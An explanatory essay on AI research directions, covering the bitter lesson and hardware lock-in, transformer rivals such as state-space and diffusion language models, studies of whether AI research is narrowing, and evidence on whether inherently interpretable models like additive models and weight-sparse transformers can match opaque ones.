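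A hypothetical example shows why researchers keep choosing methods that are eventually overtaken. A hand-built system scores 70% and barely improves, while a learning system starts at 50% but gains five points each time computing power doubles. If power doubles every two years, the learning system needs eight years to catch up. A researcher with a three-year grant would reasonably work on the hand-built system.

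The learning system resembles the slow starter in Arthur's model, except that it does not depend on adopters to improve. It benefits from cheaper computing even while almost nobody uses it, because customers who buy computers for other purposes pay for the advances in hardware.

Sutton's argument is strong because the pattern recurs in separate fields and the winners were usually outsiders. In 2012 deep learning did not yet have specialised chips or most of the field's researchers, so lock-in in its favour can explain how it stayed dominant but not how it won. Hooker suspected in 2020 that the returns from making networks bigger were running out, but the enormous progress since then has supported Sutton.

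Other support for the bitter lesson is weaker than it looks. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study which found that 20 years of computer vision papers adhered strongly to Sutton's principles. But researchers who had only copied their peers would have produced the same papers.

Sutton also compares learning mainly with hand-built knowledge. Support vector machines and decision trees learn from data too, and Koch and Peterson say these methods lost because they could not exploit graphics chips and huge datasets as fully as deep learning could. Sutton and Hooker partly agree, since both think computing power determined which method won. Sutton treats its growth as one general trend, while Hooker argues that a particular kind of computing became cheap and that a different kind might have helped a different method.

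### How to tell merit from lock-in

A fair test would train rival designs at several sizes and compare how quickly each improves. It would measure accuracy against both the number of arithmetic operations and cost. If a rival needed more operations than the incumbent to reach the same accuracy at every size, and the gap widened as models grew, it would be the worse design by this standard. If it needed the same number of operations but ran slowly on existing chips, its disadvantage would come from the hardware.

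The hardest part of comparing designs is giving each one equal effort. Thousands of people have tuned transformers for years, so a new design that scores a few points lower may only need more tuning. Hooker admits that it is difficult to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The most informative evidence comes when a company pays to develop a rival design at full scale.

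Even that test would show only which design is more accurate or cheaper. A design that does worse in a fair test could still be easier to understand.

### When neural networks were the neglected design

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network, the perceptron, in the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not solve certain problems, and interest collapsed. Networks with extra layers overcame this limit in the 1980s, but by the early 2000s most researchers had abandoned them again because they were slow and difficult to train. A small group that included LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them.

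Neural networks returned in much the same way as the electric car. People who played video games paid for better graphics chips, just as buyers of portable electronics had paid for better batteries. In the meantime, a few specialists preserved the skills.

Unsuitable hardware was only part of the reason for the delay. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew almost 3,000-fold in the 23 years between LeNet and AlexNet. In 1989, even a chip with an ideal layout for neural networks would have been far too weak, and nobody had a dataset like ImageNet.

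This history is good evidence that a design can still be adopted after decades of neglect. But like any success story, it doesn't show how many other ideas from the 1960s still lack suitable machines.

### Rivals to the transformer in late 2026

Transformers need a lot of computation and memory to process long texts. Their central operation, attention, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. To generate text, the model must also store data about every earlier token and read it all again for each new one. State-space models and a related technique called linear attention instead keep a summary of fixed size, which saves a great deal of memory but can lose details.

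Developers have mostly combined the two. IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, has nine state-space layers for every attention layer and needs over 70% less memory for long texts, according to *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs*, in the newsletter trilogyai. But the Chinese company MiniMax went back to ordinary attention after linear attention proved inaccurate in reasoning and long conversations, according to the AI researcher and writer Raschka in *Beyond Standard LLMs*.

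Moonshot, another Chinese company, persisted with linear attention, trying it in a 48-billion-parameter model in 2025 and then in Kimi K3, a model almost 60 times larger whose weights it released in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that 69 of K3's 93 main layers use linear attention, and that its successor, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69. Such a hybrid can compete near the top. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests K3 generally came out ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

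K3 is also a useful measure of switching costs. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the new design broke most of the assumptions in the software that runs such models. Engineers from Moonshot and NVIDIA helped adapt the software, which worked with K3 on launch day. Moonshot also wrote graphics-chip code to make the new layers fast and published it for others to use. Switching was costly, but a well-funded company could afford it within a normal product cycle.

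The leading American companies do not disclose their designs in detail, so outsiders cannot tell how far they have gone in the same direction.

Nearly all language models produce one token at a time, whereas a diffusion language model starts with a rough or blank block of text and refines many tokens together. This gives it an advantage on today's chips, because a conventional model writing for one user performs only about two operations for each weight it fetches from memory, which leaves most of the chip idle. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an experimental Google model that refines blocks of 256 tokens and writes about 1,500 tokens a second on a single NVIDIA chip.

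Diffusion models are still far from replacing conventional ones. *Next-Concept Modeling* (Ré, 2026) notes that diffusion models lose quality quickly when they take fewer refining steps, and that they need many passes over their training data.

Diffusion language models have become cheaper to build, however, because developers can start from a conventional model. Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 with less than 10% of the data used to train the original. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, used the same method to build models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which were competitive with conventional models in mathematics and programming. Bostrom expects this kind of help from general progress, but it is available only to designs similar enough to reuse a conventional model's weights.

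All of these rivals are deep neural networks that run on the same chips as the transformer, and nobody designed them to make their reasoning easier to follow. Developers adopted them to save time and memory, which reduces a company's costs whether or not benchmark scores reflect it.

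## Has AI research become narrower?

Computer science papers have grown more alike since 2015, and a fast-growing share of papers at AI conferences are about language models. It is less clear whether AI research itself has narrowed. In the most thorough study of the question, the field's range of topics widened until about 2017 and then stopped widening, but the study's data end in 2020. None of these measurements shows that researchers have abandoned the alternatives to deep learning.

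### Variety, balance and disparity

The thematic diversity of a body of research depends on three properties, which the science policy scholar Andy Stirling named variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of topics, balance is how evenly the papers divide among them, and disparity is how much the topics differ. He considered each property necessary but not sufficient for diversity, according to *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018). A field with 100 topics is not very diverse if 99% of its papers are about one of them, or if all 100 are minor variations on a single theme.

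The Rao–Stirling index puts all this into one number. Rao proposed it in 1982 for mathematical biology, and Stirling suggested in 2007 that it could measure diversity in science and technology, as *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) recounts. The formula is

Δ = Σ p(i) × p(j) × d(i, j),

where p(i) and p(j) are the shares of papers on topics i and j, and d(i, j) is the distance between the topics, from 0 for identical to 1 for as different as possible. The sum runs over all pairs of topics and counts each pair in both directions. The result is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

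If three topics are equally distant and have equal shares, each pair contributes 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, and the three pairs add up to 0.67. The next table compares this field with some others.

| Shares of papers | Distances between topics | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal shares | All 1 | 0.67 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | All 1 | 0.34 |
| Three equal shares | Two of the topics only 0.2 apart, otherwise 1 | 0.49 |
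| Two equal shares | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two-thirds, one-sixth, one-sixth | All 1 | 0.50 |

*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects to the index for merging variety and balance into a single factor. As a result, a field with two equal topics can get the same score as one with three unequal topics.

The distances between topics are also a problem, because researchers often treat two topics as close if they tend to appear in the same papers. Once vision researchers start using language models, vision and language move closer together, and the index falls even if neither topic has gained or lost papers. Scores from different years are comparable only if the distances stay fixed, as *Interactive Overlays of Journals and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) explains.

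### A plateau after 2017

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, began with 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. They released a first version of the study in 2020. To find the AI papers, they took four categories devoted to AI and then searched the rest of the site for papers that used the same technical terms unusually often. This gave them about 100,000 papers, according to the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*

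They then ran a topic model on the papers' abstracts. The program groups words that often occur together. It produced 750 topics, and they discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret.

Klinger and colleagues measured diversity using balance by itself, the Rao–Stirling index, and an index from the economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman's index adds up the distances between topics regardless of how many papers each topic has, so a few papers on unusual topics can keep it high while nearly everyone works on the same thing.

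Balance and the Rao–Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's index rose earlier and also levelled off. By the first two measures, AI research was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, so "narrowing" is a strong word for this. The study charts each measure only in standard deviations from its own average, which shows when diversity changed but not whether the change was large.

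The plateau holds up when the method changes. Klinger and colleagues redefined AI research using citations, tried a different topic model on 50,000 papers, and built a collection with 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. The equal yearly samples matter because 60% of the original AI papers appeared after 2018 and could have dominated the choice of topics. They repeated each check 20 times with 200 to 400 topics. Most versions showed a rise in the mid-2010s followed by stagnation, and some showed a decline. Results were least consistent for Weitzman's index.

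### Topics are not methods

Klinger and colleagues link the rise in diversity to the spread of deep learning into new settings. If a hundred research groups replace a hundred different methods with neural networks, and apply them to subjects as different as X-rays and traffic, research can cover more topics while using far fewer methods. Topic diversity is therefore a poor guide to whether one design is pushing out others.

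The study's figures for individual areas are slightly better evidence on that question. Topics typical of arXiv's general AI category, which leans towards symbolic methods, lost ground relative to computer vision and language. Statistical methods outside deep learning declined slightly from the mid-2010s. But topics typical of the category for neural and evolutionary computing also lost ground while neural networks were taking over, probably because researchers were by then developing those networks within applied fields such as vision.

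### What companies work on

Companies were about ten times as prominent in AI research as in the rest of arXiv. By early 2020, almost one in five AI papers involved at least one of the 15 most active companies.

Klinger and colleagues compared company research with the rest by drawing 1,000 papers from each group 30 times. The company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, search, recommendation, advertising and the efficient use of graphics chips. Universities did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

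The gap is less certain for individual organisations. The study compared 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, allowing for the year and for how much each had published. Companies were narrower in 15 of its 18 estimates, but only five estimates were clearly different from zero. The published table marks all 18 as statistically significant, which does not match the t-values printed beneath them. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though with wide margins of error. These universities also work with companies more than most, so a simple contrast between narrow companies and broad universities would be misleading.

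Company papers averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers. The medians were one and zero, so a minority of heavily cited papers accounts for most of the difference. When the study adjusted for a paper's year and number of institutions, company papers received about 2.5 times as many citations as others. Adjusting for topic as well reduced this to about 2.1 times, so subject matter explains part of the difference.

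Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at funding instead of authorship, searching the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Companies had funded 4% of the papers from 2016, 11% from 2020 and 9% from 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite each other, but the excess was only about 2%.

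Citations show which papers other researchers noticed, but they do not prove that companies changed what anyone chose to study. Companies may hire and fund people who would have written influential papers anyway. Influence also does not have to mean repetition. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which papers by industry teams were both more highly cited and more likely to be disruptive.

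Industry's lead is much greater in finished systems. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*.

### Computer science papers are converging

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. The researchers calculated how often each scientific term appeared in each paper, then measured the distance between pairs of papers. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. They averaged this distance over 100,000 random pairs a year, which gives a measure very similar to the Rao–Stirling index with every paper treated as its own topic.

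The average distance between computer science papers fell almost in a straight line, by 0.016 over the decade. The distance barely changed in mathematics and physics. The fall began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI writing tools cannot have started it. It slowed from about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 to about 0.0011 a year afterwards, though whether the slowdown is statistically significant depends on the test.

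A fall of 0.016 from a typical distance of about 0.98 can reflect a large relative increase in overlap, because two random papers have so little in common. Suppose two papers match exactly in a share s of their terminology and have nothing else in common. The distance between them is then √(1 − s), so a distance of 0.98 corresponds to an overlap of 4%, and a distance of 0.964 to an overlap of 7%.

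Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the convergence to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. Changes in vocabulary support this explanation. "Deep learning" rose from the 152nd most common term in 2015 to the 31st in 2025, and "language model" from 970th to 28th.

Some of the convergence may be in format rather than content. Health and life science papers also seemed to be growing more alike, but most of that trend disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licences, ethics approval and the like. They did not apply this filter to computer science, where the share of papers following a common five-section template grew from 25% to 55%. The list of common terms includes conference names, such as "neural information processing systems", which climbed from 107th to 15th, so two papers that cite the same conference look slightly more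 similar whatever they are about.

The larger problem is that these figures cover all of computer science. Suppose that two AI papers are on average 0.95 apart and any other pair of papers is 0.98 apart. If AI grows from 20% of computer science to 60%, the overall average drops from 0.979 to 0.969, even though AI research is as diverse as before. With these invented numbers, AI's growth alone would produce more than half of the measured fall. The result is good evidence that AI is taking over computer science, but much weaker evidence that AI research is narrowing.

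### The surge in language models

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences.

| Year | All papers | Papers with a "language model" keyword | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 7.8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 18.8% | 16,080 |

The share more than doubled in two years, but the number of other papers also grew by 44% because the conferences accepted many more papers overall. Khanbayov and Kurban describe research as consolidating around fewer themes, though they do not calculate a diversity index. They see this most at ACL, the main conference on language processing, where several older specialities have stagnated or shrunk. At NeurIPS, established subjects such as optimisation still had many papers even as their shares fell.

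Part of the surge may come from researchers changing where they publish. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that language researchers published about 4% of their work at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. A researcher who moves from a specialist language conference outside the five to NeurIPS adds to the count without changing research topic.

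A keyword also covers very different kinds of work, so a paper that tries to reverse-engineer a language model counts the same as one that makes the model bigger. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a trained network do, rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025, and papers on state-space models rose from 3 to 42.

Some subjects did shrink in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 2019–2021 with 2022–2024 and finds fewer papers on classical machine-learning topics in the later period. The five steepest declines were in classical inference, the theory of fairness, graph learning, the training of deep networks, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience. The list includes the training of deep networks, so the decline was not limited to alternatives to deep learning.

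### More benchmarks, not fewer

Recent figures do not show AI research narrowing to tests on the same few datasets, though benchmark scores have guided the field since the 1980s, as Koch and Peterson's history describes. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Papers about benchmarks rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in 2025, though the 2025 data are incomplete. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while tests of mathematics and general knowledge spread rapidly from 2023. Xue and colleagues attribute the growth in benchmark papers partly to interest in qualities other than performance, such as fairness and robustness.

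*No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) measures how concentrated the use of benchmarks is in one speciality, AI models that analyse data about the Earth's surface. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all benchmarks equally and 1 if they use only one. The coefficient was 0.51 and did not rise steadily after 2023. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. The complaint in this speciality is the opposite of narrowness, because researchers share so few benchmarks that nobody can tell which model is best.

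### Work that nobody publishes

All these studies count publications, so they miss research that companies don't publish. Klinger and colleagues expected this work to be mostly applied, and thought that including it would have made AI research look less diverse. That was a reasonable guess in 2020. Since then, according to the United Nations University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest systems, such as the amount of training data. A company could now be testing an unusual design at great expense without publishing anything that these studies would count.

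### When convergence is a good sign

Researchers also converge when they have found something that works. If neural networks translate better than every other method, translation researchers ought to switch to them, and the switch will lower a diversity index. The OECD essay concedes that concentration might make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends.

Klinger and colleagues argue for diversity because deep learning has weaknesses, and someone should be ready with another method if those prove serious. Neglected methods can also improve the dominant one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, a much older technique. Neither argument establishes how much diversity is enough, and Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may be useless, for example if academics keep to old methods because they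 lack the skills or computers for new ones.

They propose that it would be more useful for future work to measure the minimum level of activity a research topic needs to survive. Counting papers would not be enough to find this minimum, because survival also depends on whether students are still learning the approach from people who know how to make it work.

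## Can inherently interpretable models match opaque ones?

Counts of papers show which methods researchers neglect, but not how well those methods would have worked. There is more direct evidence about inherently interpretable models, which people can follow without a separate explanation added later. On tabular data such as medical records, they often predict as well as opaque models. In language, nobody has built one that comes close to the leading systems. Of the two most developed attempts, one makes only the last step of the calculation readable, and the other needs at least a hundred times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability.

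### Rudin's case against black boxes

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop using black boxes for important decisions and use interpretable models instead. She used "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Her paper is titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

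One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS used data on Florida defendants to produce a three-line rule. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it without a computer.

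Many organisations keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misleads people in the other 10%, and they can't tell which cases those are.

She also suggests why black boxes stay in use where a simple model would do. A company can charge for a secret formula, but hardly anyone would pay for a three-line rule. Finding a good simple model can also take more expertise than training an opaque one. These obstacles differ from lock-in, because a court could switch to the short rule and lose nothing even if every other court kept COMPAS.

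### Rashomon sets

Why expect a simple and accurate model to exist at all? The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model f that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε,

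where L is a model's error and ε is a small margin that the user chooses.

Rudin reasons that if this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can follow. This is plausible because the inputs in real data overlap. Age, blood pressure and general health all carry some of the same information about a patient, so models can rely on different combinations of them and do about equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) reports that different learning methods tend to perform similarly when the set is large. Comparing several methods may therefore be an easy way to tell whether to look for a simple model.

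The Rashomon effect also weakens post-hoc explanations. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the start-up Guide Labs cites research in which models with nearly identical accuracy produced contradictory explanations, with the same factor raising the prediction in one model and lowering it in another. An accurate explanation of one network may therefore reveal little about the subject it was trained on.

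Rudin's argument makes a competitive simple model likely for many datasets, but it doesn't guarantee one for any of them. L(best) depends on the best model anyone has found, so a better opaque model can leave all the simple ones outside the set.

### Several meanings of "interpretable"

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people use the word "interpretable" for several different properties. Some mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Others mean that each part of the model has its own meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Others mean only that someone can helpfully explain the output afterwards.

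A model can have one of these properties without the others. A person can easily work through CORELS's rule for defendants by hand, but not a list of ten thousand rules. Lipton argued that a linear model with thousands of obscure inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Whether interpretable models match opaque ones therefore depends on how much of the model people expect to understand.

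### Adding up the evidence

A generalized additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here the x's are inputs such as age, and E[y] is the expected outcome, for example the probability p of a heart attack. β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. The function g converts E[y] to a scale on which contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In a linear model every curve must be a straight line, but here risk can rise slowly until age 50 and quickly after that.

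Suppose the starting value is −3.0, being 68 adds 1.2, poor general health adds 0.9 and smoking adds 0.5. The total is −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 40%. Without the 0.5 for smoking, the total is −0.9 and the probability is 29%.

The explainable boosting machine is a modern version that builds each curve from many small corrections. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and sex, and people can inspect each of these terms as a coloured grid. Its main limitation compared with an opaque model is that it leaves out combinations of three or more inputs.

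Readable curves can expose dangerous mistakes. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this type on pneumonia patients and found that asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. Doctors had been giving patients with asthma more intensive care, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Because asthma had its own term in the sum, doctors could find and remove it.

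### Heart attacks in a national survey

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) compares ten kinds of model on data from 442,067 people in an American health survey. The models had to identify the 5.7% who said a doctor had told them they'd had a heart attack. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person from this group above a randomly chosen person outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

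Earlier studies often reported scores near 0.89. All ten models reached that level, but only when their inputs included a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which are often consequences of heart trouble. Without those two inputs, every model's score fell by about 0.05.

| Model | Type | Score without the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Foundation model for tables | 0.8440 |
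| CatBoost | Combination of many decision trees | 0.8439 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Small neural network | 0.8432 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Combination of many decision trees | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 | Foundation model for tables | 0.8395 |

With a margin of 0.005, all ten models belong to the Rashomon set. With a margin of 0.002, six remain, including the additive one.

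The additive model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics chip. The researchers did not try to speed up the published version of TabICL, and the times exclude training, which the additive model needs and TabICL does not. Even so, the difference would matter to a health service that screens millions of people.

This result supports Rudin, but the survey was an easy test for interpretable models. Plain logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best model, so the answers contained few complicated patterns for an opaque model to use.

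The models' predictions also differed despite their equal scores. The additive model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. Training may explain part of that difference, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare heart-attack cases in every model except the foundation models. Still, some people would probably get a different result from an equally accurate model.

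At the study's screening threshold, the additive model detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. The researchers cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to one by editing the model's curves and starting values. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about equally well, and this can also be done with an opaque model. The readable model's advantage was in diagnosing the problem. A gap of four points remained after removing the terms that mentioned sex, because other inputs carried much of the same information.

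### Small tables

The case for opaque models is stronger when data are scarce. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN and reported that it beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows, in a comparison covering more than 50 datasets.

*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model of that name works. Most methods train from scratch on each new table, but TabPFN's developers trained it once, on roughly 130 million artificial datasets. To make each dataset, a program drew a random network of causes and effects and generated rows from it. TabPFN, a transformer with about seven million weights, received some of the rows and had to predict outcomes for the rest. A user can now give it a real table and get predictions immediately, without further training. In effect, it averages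 the predictions of the causal networks that could plausibly have produced the table.

Training on artificial tables helps most when there are few rows. Dozens of different curves may fit data on 300 patients, and this training gives TabPFN a sensible way to choose among them. With hundreds of thousands of rows, the data can largely determine which curve is right. TabPFN came last in the heart-attack study, where it could use only samples of 10,000 rows at a time, while TabICL used all 265,240 training rows.

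Zhang and colleagues also found that TabPFN sometimes beat the lasso, a standard linear method, on data that followed a linear pattern. A simple method therefore doesn't always perform best, even when the underlying pattern is simple.

Its developers have since released TabPFN-2.5, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5. *TabPFN-2.5* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2.5 beat default XGBoost on every classification dataset of up to 10,000 rows in its tests. The paper also describes a way to convert the model into a much faster network or set of trees. XGBoost is itself opaque, so these tests don't directly compare TabPFN with additive models. But additive models rarely beat well-tuned trees, so they probably also trail TabPFN on many small tables.

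Rudin's argument is therefore most convincing for large tables whose columns already mean something. Text is much harder, because an additive model that gave each word a fixed contribution would treat "bad" the same in "bad film" and "not a bad film". For images, where single pixels mean nothing, Rudin's own group built a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples.

### A network with most of its connections removed

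In an ordinary language model, one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by removing connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. They started with a full network and gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 was left. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share its work with many others.

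The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next symbols. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right symbol a probability of about 86%. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. Performance on a task collapsed when they disabled only its circuit.

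In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. One signal marks where the quotation opened, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error is much better evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description.

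However, the researchers traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, many parts of the models still had more than one role. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of comparable ability, partly because current chips and software run dense networks more efficiently. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult.

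Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If the same 100- to 1,000-fold penalty applied at that size, a sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, which is more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

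### Bridges to ordinary models

Because sparse models need so much computing power, the OpenAI team also tried using one to explain an ordinary model. They trained a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one and linked the two at every layer with a bridge, which converts each model's internal numbers into the other's. Training favoured bridges that let the two models swap layers and still predict what the dense model would have predicted alone.

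In one test, the team gave the models a quotation that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal to the value for a single mark and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to end the quotation with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in another task, about whether a line of code should end with a colon.

A bridge between a dense model and a sparse one is a gateway technology, like the rotary converter that linked direct and alternating current. With a bridge, a developer could keep an efficient dense model and build a sparse companion for one important subject, such as deception. But the companion would be a post-hoc explanation of the dense model, so Rudin's question about how often such an explanation matches the original would apply again.

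Later work has examined sparse models one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. The weight passed if the rule accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect and applied to no more than half of the text.

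On fresh text, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text, so a fairer comparison is between two models that Drori built in 2026 with the same architecture and the same collection of simple stories. The figures for that pair were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

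Sparsity makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, while a full explanation would have to cover what it does. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's sparse model has a dense output layer, which recovers some of the ability lost to sparsity.

### A language model with labelled concepts

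Guide Labs chose a cheaper approach with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights that fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens. The company released the model in February 2026 and described it fully in June.

Inside an ordinary language model, many layers of calculation produce a long list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. An output layer then converts h into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B has an extra layer between these two steps, which splits the list into three parts:

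h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is the sum of 33,732 possible labelled concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. The second, u, does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels. Whatever remains goes into ε. The score for a token y is then

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) is the list of output weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. This equation is exact. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into a single stock. The labelled concept that contributed most to part of the reply was "Risk and Danger", followed by "Investing and Capital Markets".

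Guide Labs used other AI models to create the labels and attach them to more than a trillion tokens of training text. It then tested 34 of the labels by showing people the words most strongly associated with each concept and asking them to rate how well different labels fitted those words. The AI-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

The final step closely resembles a generalized additive model, with concepts in place of variables such as age and smoking. Anyone can check a patient's age, but the activity of "Risk and Danger" comes from 32 layers of ordinary, opaque network, so only the final step has meaningful parts in Lipton's sense. Guide Labs acknowledges that these layers are opaque and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

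### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the concept layer adds a small, fixed overhead. The number of concepts stays constant as the rest of the network grows, so the layer's share falls from about 89% of the smallest model the company considered to 4% of Steerling-8B and less than 1% of a frontier model.

Guide Labs also trained small models with and without the layer, and found that errors fell slightly faster with it as computing power increased. This was probably because the layer had made the smallest models worse. Training the largest of these test models took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as many, and Guide Labs compares it with other companies' models instead of an identical one without the layer. The evidence therefore suggests that the layer makes performance slightly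 worse, but Guide Labs hasn't measured this effect at 8 billion weights.

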